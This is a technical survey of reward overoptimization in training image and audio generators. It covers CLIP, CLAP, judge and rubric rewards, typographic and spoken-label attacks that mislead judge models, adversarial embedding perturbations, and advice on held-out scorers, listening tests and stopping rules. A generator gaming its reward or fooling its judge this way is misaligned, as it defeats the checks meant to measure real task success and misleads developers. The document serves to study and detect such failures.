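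ICT, the other measure of text match, was still rising at step 400, so the run does not prove that prompt adherence got worse. The generator may have followed its prompts better while making less attractive pictures. Whether that counts as overoptimization depends on what the developer wanted the CLIP score to represent. The table also contains no human ratings.

Ba and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that weak predictors of human preference are easier to exploit. Given pairs of images, CLIP picked the one people preferred 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for HPS, 87.6 for ICT and 88.5 for HP. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by the same group, so ICT's figure may overstate its accuracy.

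The other explanation is that prompts differ in how high a good image can score, while training aims at one target for all of them. That target is a constant from which the criticized loss subtracts the rewards, so it has no effect on the gradient. The harm must therefore come from continuing to push on prompts whose images already score as high as good images can, since only exploiting the reward can raise those scores further.

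### Written words that misled a judge

Judges built on language models fail in a different way. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that lead to high rewards. In one experiment, LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, described each generated picture. The reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt, measured with BERTScore, a text-comparison metric.

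When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write text in the image. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The misspelt caption was close enough to "six turtles" to influence LLaVA's description, so the generator earned a reward despite drawing the wrong number. Researchers call this a typographic attack. DDPO had no access to LLaVA's gradient, but it could learn the trick from enough samples in which something like lettering raised the reward. Black and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how often it occurred.

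Training also had a subtler effect on pictures for prompts such as a bear washing dishes. The pictures matched their prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, although the reward wasn't designed to favor that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may appear mostly as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. Only the second would be a flaw in the judge, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

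They also trained a generator on ImageReward, a model of human preference, and checked it with a separate predictor of aesthetic appeal. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell within the first 25,000 reward calculations. They describe this overoptimization as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. In their other experiments, they took examples from the last checkpoint they found before the images deteriorated, so these show what the method can do when a person decides when to stop training.

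### Four reward settings and a shared blind spot

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open image generator. The rewards were HPS, which is CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and the sum of the HPS and Grounding DINO scores. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores, including the rewards.

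Each reward mostly improved the scores closest to it. Training the smaller generator on the detector or on ORM lowered the aesthetic and preference scores. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were present, and the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. The pictures changed accordingly, with glaring, oversaturated colours under HPS and plain scenes with centred objects under the detector and ORM. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found much the same with other generators. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colours, and a reward that checks for objects often led to missing backgrounds.

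Hong and colleagues also found structural artefacts in all four of their settings, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they built 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one with an artefact, and counted how often each scorer preferred the clean image, with ties counted as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Artefact higher | Accuracy |
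|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

HPS and the detector have similar accuracy but fail differently. HPS always ranks the two images, but its rankings on artefacts are close to chance. The detector gives both images the same score in 71 per cent of pairs, and when the scores differ it is right 78 per cent of the time. Training on the detector therefore does not penalise most artefacts, whereas training on HPS often rewards them. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance. A judge whose instructions Hong and colleagues tuned to look for artefacts reached 80 per cent accuracy.

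Their benchmark results complicate this account. GPT-4o, which was not used in the original rewards, graded each generator's images on prompt match, realism and aesthetic quality, with higher scores being better.

| Reward in training | 1B: match | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: match | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
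| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Every reward improved all three of the smaller generator's grades, even realism. The trained generator's images did have artefacts, but the original's were evidently worse overall. The larger generator started out much better, and training it with HPS raised aesthetics but lowered both match and realism. This fits the finding that stronger language models have less to gain from the same reward. GPT-4o may also miss some artefacts, and no people graded these images, so we can't tell from the table how much training raised or lowered quality.

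### Carrying the findings over to audio

CLAP applies CLIP's contrastive training to audio, so it should share the weaknesses that come from that training. Following CLAP's gradient will probably produce clips that score higher without sounding closer to the prompt, and training a generator for a long time with CLAP as the only reward will probably damage properties that CLAP measures poorly. LAION-CLAP also learned from far fewer pairs than CLIP, which gives no reason to expect it to be more robust.

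Audio rewards are likely to miss artefacts too, particularly if they check only whether each event is present, because a bark with a metallic ring can be as detectable as a clean one. The audio counterpart of plain scenes with centred objects is likely to be clips with clearly separated events and no background sound, which Kuan and colleagues' Qwen judge may already favour.

Many audio-language models understand speech, so a voice that says "a car starts" might lead a judge to score a clip as if it contained a car, much as the lettering influenced LLaVA. A developer can test this before training by mixing spoken event names into clips that lack the events and checking whether the judge's scores rise.

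Other findings are specific to images. Oversaturated colours, extra limbs and the greyscale test have no direct equivalents in audio, and the number of steps before Janus-Pro collapsed cannot be used to predict when an audio generator will. Training also can't raise an audio score by changing parts of the signal that the encoder never receives, such as frequencies above the Microsoft models' limit, but those parts can deteriorate without lowering the reward.

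## Overoptimization in sound and music generators

To show that a sound or music generator has overoptimized its reward, researchers need a second measure that was not used in training. Published audio studies use three kinds. The weakest is another automatic evaluator, such as an aesthetics predictor, because when two imperfect scores disagree, either could be wrong. A direct measurement of something the prompt requested, such as tempo, is better. The best is a listening test that compares clips from before and after training, but few studies include one.

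### A rubric as the reward

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (October 2026) has the most detailed audio evidence. The researchers trained MusicGen-small, an open autoregressive model with 300 million parameters, and ACE-Step v1, an open flow-matching model with 3.5 billion. The judges were Music Flamingo, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, used without fine-tuning.

Each judge received the clip, the prompt and a rubric, and rated seven qualities from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted average of the ratings. Prompt alignment had a weight of 0.25. Style and instrumentation, structure and ending, and production quality had 0.15 each, and melody, rhythm and overall musicality had 0.10 each.

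Only prompt alignment and style depend mainly on the prompt, and together they have 40 per cent of the weight. A polished clip in the wrong genre can therefore outscore a rough clip that follows the prompt. The polished clip scores 6.2 if it gets 2 on these two criteria and 9 on everything else, while the rough clip scores 6.0 if it gets 9 on these two and 4 on everything else.

For DPO, the researchers generated six clips for each of 4,416 captions from MusicCaps, a set of expert-written music descriptions. They paired each of the two highest-scoring clips with each of the two lowest, and dropped pairs with similar scores. In separate runs, they ranked the same clips by a single automatic metric instead: the CLAP score, SongEval (which predicts musicians' ratings of songs) or Audiobox-Aesthetics (which predicts ratings of audio quality and appeal). They also used these three metrics for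 evaluation on 553 captions outside the training set.

The researchers also trained ACE-Step with DiffusionNFT, which generates new clips for every update. Like GRPO, it compares each clip's reward with the average for its prompt, but it needs no probabilities for the sampling steps. It mixes the finished clip with noise and trains the network to recover it, with the loss

$$\rho\,\ell^{+}+(1-\rho)\,\ell^{-},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{A}{10}$$

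plus a penalty for drifting from the original generator. $A$ is the clip's advantage, limited to between −5 and 5. $\ell^{+}$ is the error of the network's prediction $v$, and $\ell^{-}$ is the error of the mirrored prediction $2v_{\text{old}}-v$, where $v_{\text{old}}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. For an average clip, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the two terms roughly cancel. An advantage of 2 gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which pulls the network towards the clip, and an advantage of −2 pushes it away.

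DiffusionNFT divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each prompt's group, so a group with nearly equal scores has little influence if scores vary more in other groups.

### When another evaluator falls

The table shows how DPO changed MusicGen-small's average scores.

| Clips ranked by | CLAP score | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.0129 | +0.0510 | −0.1871 |
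| SongEval | +0.0054 | +0.1951 | −0.3453 |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | −0.0186 | −0.0529 | +0.5842 |
| Music Flamingo's rubric | +0.0055 | +0.0104 | +0.0354 |
| Qwen2-Audio's rubric | +0.0051 | +0.0222 | +0.0315 |
| Qwen3-Omni's rubric | +0.0013 | +0.0031 | +0.0311 |
| Score before training | 0.23 | 2.22 to 2.24 | 6.48 to 6.51 |

Training on CLAP-ranked pairs raised the CLAP score by about 6 per cent but lowered the Audiobox-Aesthetics score by about 3 per cent. Audiobox does not receive the prompt, so the drop suggests worse sound quality rather than worse adherence to the prompt. Similarity rewards do not always cause this loss. Cideron and colleagues found that training on MuLan raised predicted quality, and Bai and colleagues found that training on CLAP raised predicted aesthetics.

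All three rubric runs improved all three evaluators' scores, which the paper interprets as a sign that rubrics resist overoptimization. However, these runs changed the scores far less. The largest Audiobox gain from a rubric was about a seventeenth of the gain from ranking by Audiobox itself. Overoptimization depends on how far training moves the generator, and the paper doesn't report that distance, so the rubric runs may have avoided trade-offs simply because they changed the generator little.

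Some of the gains may also be noise. Before training, average scores varied by up to 0.02 on SongEval and 0.03 on Audiobox between runs with different random seeds, and the rubric gains on these metrics are about that size or smaller. The comparison used the same seeds for trained and untrained clips, which removes some of the noise, but the published tables give no margins of error.

DPO had little effect on ACE-Step, and ranking its clips by CLAP even lowered the CLAP score by 0.0043. One of these runs had almost no data because only 30 of the pairs ranked by Qwen2-Audio met the required gap. DiffusionNFT changed the same generator much more. In the table below, "together" means the judge gave all seven ratings in one answer, and "separately" means it gave each in a new conversation.

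| Judge | Ratings | CLAP score | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | Together | −0.0392 | −0.2249 | −0.9210 |
| Music Flamingo | Separately | +0.0127 | +0.0528 | +0.1917 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Together | −0.0576 | +1.1983 | +0.8848 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Separately | −0.0753 | +0.6062 | +0.5142 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Together | +0.0080 | +0.0204 | +0.4183 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Separately | +0.0180 | +0.1057 | +0.3385 |
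| Score before training | | 0.22 | 1.96 | 6.32 |

When Music Flamingo rated all seven qualities together, it gave them the same value on more than 98 per cent of clips, which made the weights irrelevant. After training, its own ratings had risen on all seven qualities, but the scores from all three outside evaluators had fallen. The repeated values alone do not explain this decline, because a single overall rating could still have been a useful reward. Music Flamingo's rating also did not measure what the other evaluators score as better music.

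Asking for the ratings separately turned all three losses into gains, but the gains did not last either. In an earlier run of 200 updates with separate ratings, the checkpoints at 50 and 100 updates did better on all three evaluators than those at 150 and 200, although Music Flamingo's score kept rising. This closely matches the defining pattern of overoptimization. However, the paper describes only four checkpoints and reports no scores or listening test for them.

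Qwen2-Audio's failure matters more for prompt adherence. Under its reward, SongEval rose by up to 61 per cent, while the CLAP score fell by 26 per cent with joint ratings and 34 per cent with separate ones. The generator seems to have learned to make polished music that follows the prompt less closely. This fits Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that Qwen2-Audio's relevance rating barely changed when they gave it the wrong prompt, which means the reward could hardly penalize music that ignored the prompt. Because CLAP wasn't part of this reward, the fall in its score is better evidence of lost adherence than the fall in Audiobox after CLAP training, though nobody listened to the clips to confirm it.

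Other audio studies have found similar disagreements between evaluators. When Gu and colleagues used CLAP as the only reward, both of their other measures got worse. In the music entry by Kim and colleagues, one change to the network raised the preference score from 0.524 to 0.535 while the CLAP score fell, but only by half as much as it changed with a new random seed. *SCORE* (2025) warns of "verifier hacking" when a single reward guides audio generation, and combines CLAP with a quality score to prevent it.

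### When a measured attribute does not improve

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* also tested attributes that software can measure. The researchers trained ACE-Step with DiffusionNFT to follow requests for a tempo, a key or one to three instruments. They ran the training twice for each attribute, using the software's measurement as the reward in one run and Qwen3-Omni's rubric ratings in the other. The rubric put a weight of 0.60 on the requested attribute and 0.40 on two related qualities.

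The tempo measure uses a beat tracker. A clip scores 1 if its tempo is within 5 beats per minute (BPM) of the request, and less as the error grows, falling to 0.5 at an error of about 17 BPM. If the prompt specifies 120 BPM and the tracker detects 60, the clip scores only 0.04, even if a listener could reasonably count the beat either way.

For key, a detector has to find exactly the requested tonic and mode. For instruments, a tagger estimates how strongly each of five instruments (guitar, piano, synthesizer, bass and drums) is present. The score is

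$$\sigma\bigl(8\,(\bar p_{\text{requested}}-p_{\text{other}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\bar p_{\text{requested}}$ is the average for the requested instruments, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the highest value among the rest. A tie scores 0.5. This measure treats the prompt as a complete list, so a clip for a piano request loses points if it also has drums.

The table gives the best and final values on prompts that were not used in training.

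| Measure | Before training | Trained on the measure: best, final | Trained on the rubric: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo score | 0.27 to 0.28 | 0.555, 0.500 | 0.353, 0.353 |
| Exact key accuracy | 4.3% to 4.5% | 12.6%, 11.2% | 4.8%, 4.5% |
| Instrument score | 0.414 | 0.592, 0.538 | 0.443, 0.402 |

Musical key is the clearest case of the reward rising without any improvement in what the prompt requested. The rubric score from Qwen3-Omni kept rising, but key accuracy stayed between 4.0 and 4.8 per cent, and guessing among the 24 keys would give 4.2 per cent. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a gain of three points would have been visible. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement, because a stable tonal centre carried 0.15 of the rubric's weight, but the paper doesn't break the rise down by quality.

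This failure was predictable because, when the researchers had Qwen3-Omni rate 150 clips with known keys before training, its ratings did not separate clips in the requested key from the rest. The researchers write in the appendix that they didn't train with judges that failed this check, but they trained with the key rubric anyway.

The instrument result looks more like classic overoptimization. Training on the rubric raised the instrument score from 0.414 to 0.443 in 20 updates, but after 10 more it had fallen to 0.402, even though the rubric score kept rising. If single-clip scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, each average over the 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.013. In that case, the drop from the peak is probably real, but the final score is not clearly below the starting score.

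On tempo, training on the rubric achieved about a quarter of the gain from training on the measurement. In the paper's figures, the tempo rubric's curve is highest at the last checkpoint, after 60 updates, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that every curve peaks early.

The runs trained directly on a measurement also lost some of their gains by the end. Unstable training or overfitting to the training prompts could explain the drop, which isn't overoptimization in the usual sense because the measure that fell was the reward itself. The paper doesn't report how these runs affected the rest of the music. For example, a generator might get a good tempo score by adding an intrusive click that the beat tracker detects, and the score would not show that the music had become worse.

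*MR-FlowDPO* reports a case in which the CLAP score improved but a musical property got worse. The researchers used DPO to train a flow-matching music generator on up to three rewards: CLAP similarity to the text, predicted production quality, and a consistency score meant to make rhythm and melody coherent. They measured rhythm by the standard deviation, in BPM, of tempo estimates from separate 3.33-second windows.

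| Rewards in training | CLAP score | Tempo deviation | Production quality | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 7.77 | 7.58 | 0.78 |
| Text | 0.38 | 8.40 | 7.80 | 1.04 |
| Text and quality | 0.35 | 8.06 | 8.33 | 1.99 |
| Text, quality and consistency | 0.37 | 6.00 | 8.26 | 1.76 |

With the text reward alone, the CLAP score rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but the tempo became less steady, with its deviation growing from 7.77 to 8.40. Optimizing for CLAP does little to preserve rhythm if the score barely depends on it. The change in tempo deviation is small, though, and each estimate is rough because a 3.33-second window holds only about seven beats at 120 BPM. The paper doesn't establish whether listeners would notice the change. Also, music with an unsteady beat is flawed but may still follow the prompt.

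The consistency reward solved this problem, but the researchers noticed that its highest scores often went to silence and noise. The reward averages how confidently HuBERT, a model that learns recurring patterns in audio, assigns each moment of a clip to one of 1,024 patterns. The researchers therefore excluded clips above a maximum score when they built the preference pairs. Without that limit, DPO could have used silence as an example of consistent music.

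### What listeners heard

The rubric study's listening test used its best run, ACE-Step trained with DiffusionNFT on Qwen3-Omni's separate ratings. Seven listeners compared this generator with ACE-Step without this training on 40 captions. They preferred the trained generator in 36 of 52 judgments (69 per cent).

The listening test is too small to support a firm conclusion. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.008, but it treats the 52 judgments as independent. The paper's 95 per cent interval, which allows for variation across captions and listeners, is 48 to 89 per cent and includes an even split.

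The number of judgments is also puzzling. Each listener reportedly rated at least 10 pairs, which would make at least 70 ratings. The p-value matches a split of 36 to 16 with no ties, so the other 18 or more ratings may have been "no preference" answers. If so, listeners chose the trained generator in at most 51 per cent of all ratings and the untrained one in at most 23 per cent, which would still be a lead, but a less impressive one.

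The listeners also gave only an overall preference, so better sound could explain the result even if prompt adherence did not change. The researchers tested only a generator on which all three automatic evaluators agreed. The Qwen2-Audio runs, in which CLAP scores fell sharply while aesthetics scores rose, would have been more informative about overoptimization.

Listeners sometimes hear an improvement when automatic measures get worse. *MR-FlowDPO* had annotators compare its smaller generator before and after training on all three rewards, with 100 prompts and five annotators per pair. For match with the text, the trained generator's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24 percentage points, plus or minus about 12. Yet on the full MusicCaps set, from which the test prompts came, the CLAP score fell from 0.29 to 0.28 and the Fréchet distance rose from 2.70 to 6.47. Judged by those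 two measures alone, training made the generator worse. Better sound may have influenced the annotators' answers about text, and the researchers did not run this test on the version trained with the text reward alone.

Some studies have raised the CLAP score of individual sounds without training a generator. *Text2FX* (2024) adjusts the settings of audio effects to bring a recording closer to a description. For equalization, listeners rated 48.3 per cent of the results positively, compared with 22.2 per cent for random settings. For reverb, the figures were 51.6 and 49.0 per cent, a difference well within sampling error. Optimizing CLAP therefore improved the equalization results but neither clearly improved nor clearly harmed the reverb results.

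*Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming* (Cherep, Singh and Shand, 2024) searched a synthesizer's 78 settings for the sound with the highest LAION-CLAP similarity to a prompt. Listeners identified the resulting sounds about as often as those from the neural generators AudioGen and AudioLDM, which suggests that high scores don't usually come from meaningless noise. However, the listening test covered only ten prompts, such as "Chainsaw" and "Bicycle bell". The synthesizer probably also limited the search, because 78 settings can't produce the fine, arbitrary patterns that typically score high without matching the prompt.

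None of these studies shows listeners' ratings of adherence falling as the adherence reward rises. The studies don't rule this out either, because none of them had listeners rate adherence at several points during training.

### High scores without the requested sound

Researchers have deliberately altered audio so that an embedding model matches it to the wrong text. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) assigned a random false caption to each of 100 AudioCaps recordings, then used the embedding model's gradient to make small changes to the audio that brought its embedding closer to the caption's. The false caption became the top match for 99 per cent of recordings in both ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that embed sound, images and text. In ImageBind, similarity to the false caption reached 0.86, while genuine pairs averaged 0.21.

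The experiment did not include CLAP, but the same attack would probably work on it because its contrastive training is similar. It is much less certain that a generator would learn such patterns during training, because most training methods don't follow the gradient.

Correctly captioned recordings score well below CLAP's maximum, which leaves room for a generator to exceed them. *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction* (2024) reports an average similarity of only about 0.4 between AudioCaps recordings and their own captions, under both LAION-CLAP and Microsoft CLAP. TangoFlux reached 0.480 on AudioCaps after training. This suggests that training can push scores above what a correct match normally gets, but it doesn't prove that TangoFlux exploited CLAP, because the checkpoints may differ and real recordings often contain sounds that their captions leave out.

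A generator might also satisfy the reward by producing a voice that names the requested sound. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tested how spoken labels affect models that answer questions about videos. They added a synthetic voice that repeatedly named a wrong object, such as a horse in a video of a cat. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong answer when asked about the audio.

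| Model | Without the voice | With the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Speech can therefore mislead the kind of model that serves as a judge in systems such as *Resonate*, which rewards its generator with the probability that such a model answers "yes". The test conditions made the attack easier, because the voice was loud and repeated throughout the clip. PandaGPT, which recognises speech poorly, was hardly affected, so the weakness seems to depend on understanding the words.

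CLAP may be less vulnerable to this trick than a judge, though Chen and Ghadiyaram did not test it. Captions such as "a man speaks" usually describe the voice and not the words, so CLAP's training probably does little to link a spoken "dog" with the caption "a dog barks".

None of the published training studies, from Tango 2 to the rubric study, reports a generator that learned to make adversarial noise or speak the name of the requested sound. Embeddings and judges do have documented weaknesses that a trained audio generator could plausibly exploit. A case could have gone unnoticed, because most of these studies report average scores and few describe the clips with the highest rewards.

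### Using CLAP to detect lost adherence

CLAP is a poor check on a generator trained with CLAP as its reward, because it repeats the reward's mistakes. A second checkpoint from the same family may well share them. Agreement between two measures built on CLAP also adds little evidence. Kim and colleagues, for example, computed both the CLAP score and the Fréchet distance from a single LAION-CLAP checkpoint, the same one that *MR-FlowDPO* used for its text reward.

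A fall in CLAP score is more informative when CLAP is not the reward, as in the Qwen2-Audio runs. The fall in those runs could still partly reflect a style of audio unfamiliar to CLAP, since its similarity score depends on more than adherence to the prompt. But a real loss of adherence is likely, because the fall was more than four times the gain MusicGen-small achieved when CLAP ranked its pairs.

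Adherence to the prompt can change while the CLAP score stays steady, because the score barely responds to the order of events. The score can also fail to reflect improvements, such as the gain in relevance that listeners heard when Kuan and colleagues trained on a judge's pairs instead of CLAP's.

A second CLAP prompt isn't an independent check either. *FxSearcher* (2025) searches for audio effects that match a description. Its score subtracts the sound's similarity to a prompt about harsh, distorted and muddy audio. This may steer the search away from faults that CLAP recognizes, but CLAP computes both the match to the description and the penalty, so any fault it misses goes unpenalized.

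Other rewards have the same problem. In the tempo, key and instrument runs, the same software supplied the reward and measured the result, so those runs show gains only by that software's measure. *AutoSynth* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mix of eight rewards to train a model to program a synthesizer, and compares it with two other systems on six measures of similarity to a reference sound. Five of the measures are also among the rewards. The sixth is similarity under LanguageBind, a separate embedding model, and AutoSynth comes out ahead on that too. That result is better evidence of a real advantage than the other five together.

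## Choosing, monitoring and limiting a reward during training

A team with a generator, a few hundred prompts and enough money for about 1,000 listener judgments can use roughly half of those judgments to choose a reward before training. It should use the rest during training to check that outputs still follow the prompts more closely as the reward rises.

### Controls with known answers

For the first half, the team could generate five clips for each of 30 prompts and have three listeners rate every clip, which takes 450 judgments. Comparing a candidate scorer's ranking of the five clips for each prompt with the listeners' ratings shows how well the scorer would rank such clips in training.

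Control clips don't need listener ratings because the team already knows which ones match the prompt. For "a dog barks, then a car starts", the team can join a recorded bark and a recorded ignition in the requested order, then make one version with the order reversed and another with the ignition replaced by an unrelated sound of the same length. Silence and a clip made for another prompt are also worth adding.

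Loudness and length can distort these comparisons. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, set all their speech clips to the same loudness before scoring. On their cleanest collection, choosing the longer clip matched listeners' preferences 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for the best quality predictor. A team should test simple rules like this on its own rated clips, because a scorer that does no better adds little.

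A judge that gives several ratings needs further checks. During screening, *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* checked whether software could read the judge's answers, whether all the ratings in an answer were identical, and whether correct clips scored higher than incorrect ones. The researchers also replaced the instruments requested in the prompt with different ones, which should lower the score. When an answer was unreadable, they retried once and discarded it if the retry failed. Counting it as zero would have penalised the clip for the judge's formatting error.

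Here are invented results for three scorers on 100 prompts that each ask for a sequence of sounds. Ties count as half.

| Check | CLAP score | Judge with seven ratings | Judge asked about each event and the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with listeners | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Same-prompt pairs ranked as listeners rank them | 68% | 57% | 70% |
| Correct clip beats clip with a missing event | 88% | 66% | 90% |
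| Correct clip beats clip in reverse order | 52% | 51% | 74% |
| Correct clip scores lower with another clip's prompt | 97% | 58% | 96% |
| Answers with all ratings identical | Not applicable | 96% | 9% |

With 100 prompts, guessing gives 50 per cent with a standard error of 5 points, so 60 per cent is a reasonable minimum for each of the three control comparisons. The CLAP score falls below that minimum on order. It reaches 88 per cent on missing events, so an inability to recognise the sounds doesn't explain the failure. A team that looked only at pooled correlation would have chosen the CLAP score, because its correlation is the highest. It could still serve as a reward for prompts that don't specify an order.

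The judge with seven ratings should be dropped because it nearly always gives the same number, which hardly depends on the prompt. The last judge passes, but it was tested on clips joined from clean recordings, which are easier to judge than a generator's output, so its agreement with listeners matters too.

### How independent a held-out scorer is

During training, the team should regularly generate clips for prompts outside the training set and compute both the reward and at least one held-out score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a study of text generators, treats a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking. The same rule works for audio if the held-out scorer doesn't share the reward's mistakes.

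Suppose the reward and the held-out score each equal true adherence plus a normal error, and the two errors have equal variance and correlation $c$. If training raises the reward by $\Delta$ purely by selecting for its error, the held-out score will rise by about $c\Delta$. With $c = 0.8$, a false gain of 0.10 in the reward produces a gain of 0.08 in the held-out score, which looks like confirmation. If the errors are uncorrelated, the held-out score stays flat, so the reward's gain can be recognized as false.

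Two LAION-CLAP checkpoints probably have a high $c$. They share a loss and much of their training data, and all five LAION-CLAP checkpoints that Kuan and colleagues tested did badly on event order. If one checkpoint gives a higher score to a clip with an unusually clean engine sound, the other is likely to as well.

Judges from the same family are also only partly independent. *Resonate*, for example, uses Qwen2.5-Omni as the reward and Qwen3-Omni as the evaluator. Both have a rank correlation of about 0.59 with listeners' ratings on PAM, but equal accuracy doesn't show whether they make different mistakes. The paper also reports a Microsoft CLAP score, which is probably a more independent check on a Qwen reward, though CLAP is weak at judging the order of sounds.

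A team can estimate the overlap from its rated clips by subtracting from each score the part that listeners' ratings predict and correlating what remains. Noise in the ratings inflates this correlation for every pair of scorers, so it is better for choosing among held-out scorers than for estimating $c$.

An average score can rise even when some clips get worse. Ba and colleagues therefore count the share of images that beat the original generator's on every score, and the share that lose on every score. If two unrelated scores each improved on half the clips, both shares would be 25 per cent.

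They also tested whether statistics of the reward scores could replace such comparisons. Human experts judged that one of four image rewards, HPS, began to cause reward hacking at step 200. For 50 images generated from a single prompt, the mean and spread of the scores showed no clear break at that step. The KL divergence of the scores from a reference distribution jumped for all four rewards at once, so it could not show which reward was responsible. By step 300 the divergence had fallen back from 14–20 to 5–6, although the images still showed reward hacking.

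### A stopping rule and blind listening

The team should write down its stopping rule before training. For example, it could train for at most 1,000 steps, check the held-out score every 50, and stop early if the score is at least two standard errors below its previous best at two checks in a row. It would then return to the checkpoint with the best score.

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score also makes that score likely to overstate the checkpoint's quality. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent measurement errors, the highest-scoring one will on average score 1.5 standard errors too high. The team should measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts. Many of the attribute curves in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* peaked early, but its main comparison avoided this bias by evaluating every DiffusionNFT run after 125 updates, a number fixed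 in advance.

The remaining listener judgments are for finding mistakes that the automatic scorers share. Three listening checks, each with 60 pairs of clips and three listeners per pair, take 540 judgments. Each pair has one clip from the trained generator and one from the original, both made from the same prompt and played in random order. Listeners should not know which is which or how either scored. They should choose the clip that follows the prompt better, and they can note anything odd, such as a voice naming the requested sound. Asking about sound quality as well would take more judgments or leave room for fewer pairs.

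Half of the pairs should be a random sample, and the other half should contain the clips with the largest gains in reward over the original generator's clip for the same prompt. The team should rank clips by gain rather than by reward because some prompts get higher scores whatever the clip. Suppose 12 of 600 clips exploit the reward and have the largest gains. A random sample of 30 has about a 55 per cent chance of missing all of them, but the 30 clips with the largest gains would include all 12.

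The random sample is needed to estimate the overall effect and can reveal faults that the reward does not penalise, but it is too small to detect subtle changes. With 30 pairs and 90 judgments, the standard error of a win rate is between 5 and 9 points, depending on how strongly the listeners agree, so even a 60 per cent win rate could be due to chance.

Listeners' agreement with the scorer may also change as the generator improves. Asonitis and colleagues found that SCOREQ, a speech-quality predictor, chose the clip that listeners preferred in 90.9 per cent of pairs from older systems with audible faults, but in 50.2 per cent of pairs from clean commercial systems. Listeners also agreed less with one another on the commercial systems. When the researchers split each pair's listeners into two random groups, the groups' majorities matched 81 per cent of the time on the older systems and 53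 per cent on the commercial ones. Listeners should agree more easily on whether a clip contains a car than on which voice sounds more natural. Even so, the team should use the ratings from each listening check to retest the reward on the current generator's clips.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the divergence from the original generator. If training could maximise this objective perfectly, the new probability of a clip $x$ would be

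$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is its reward. Suppose a clip that exploits the reward is originally 1,000 times less likely than a correct clip but scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, its relative probability grows by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, so it remains rare. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the faulty clip becomes 22 times as likely as the correct one. A genuinely better clip with the same lead in reward would gain by the same factor. The penalty therefore limits how far training goes, without making the reward any better at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

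Experiments with image generators are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed the rise of the reward, but that runs with and without it had similar faults once they reached similar rewards. They give no measurements for this comparison.

Asonitis and colleagues trained a speech generator on a single quality score, and it collapsed despite a KL weight of 0.1. Its score on UTMOS, a held-out predictor of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.51 to 1.23. A larger weight might have prevented this, but with a smaller gain in the reward.

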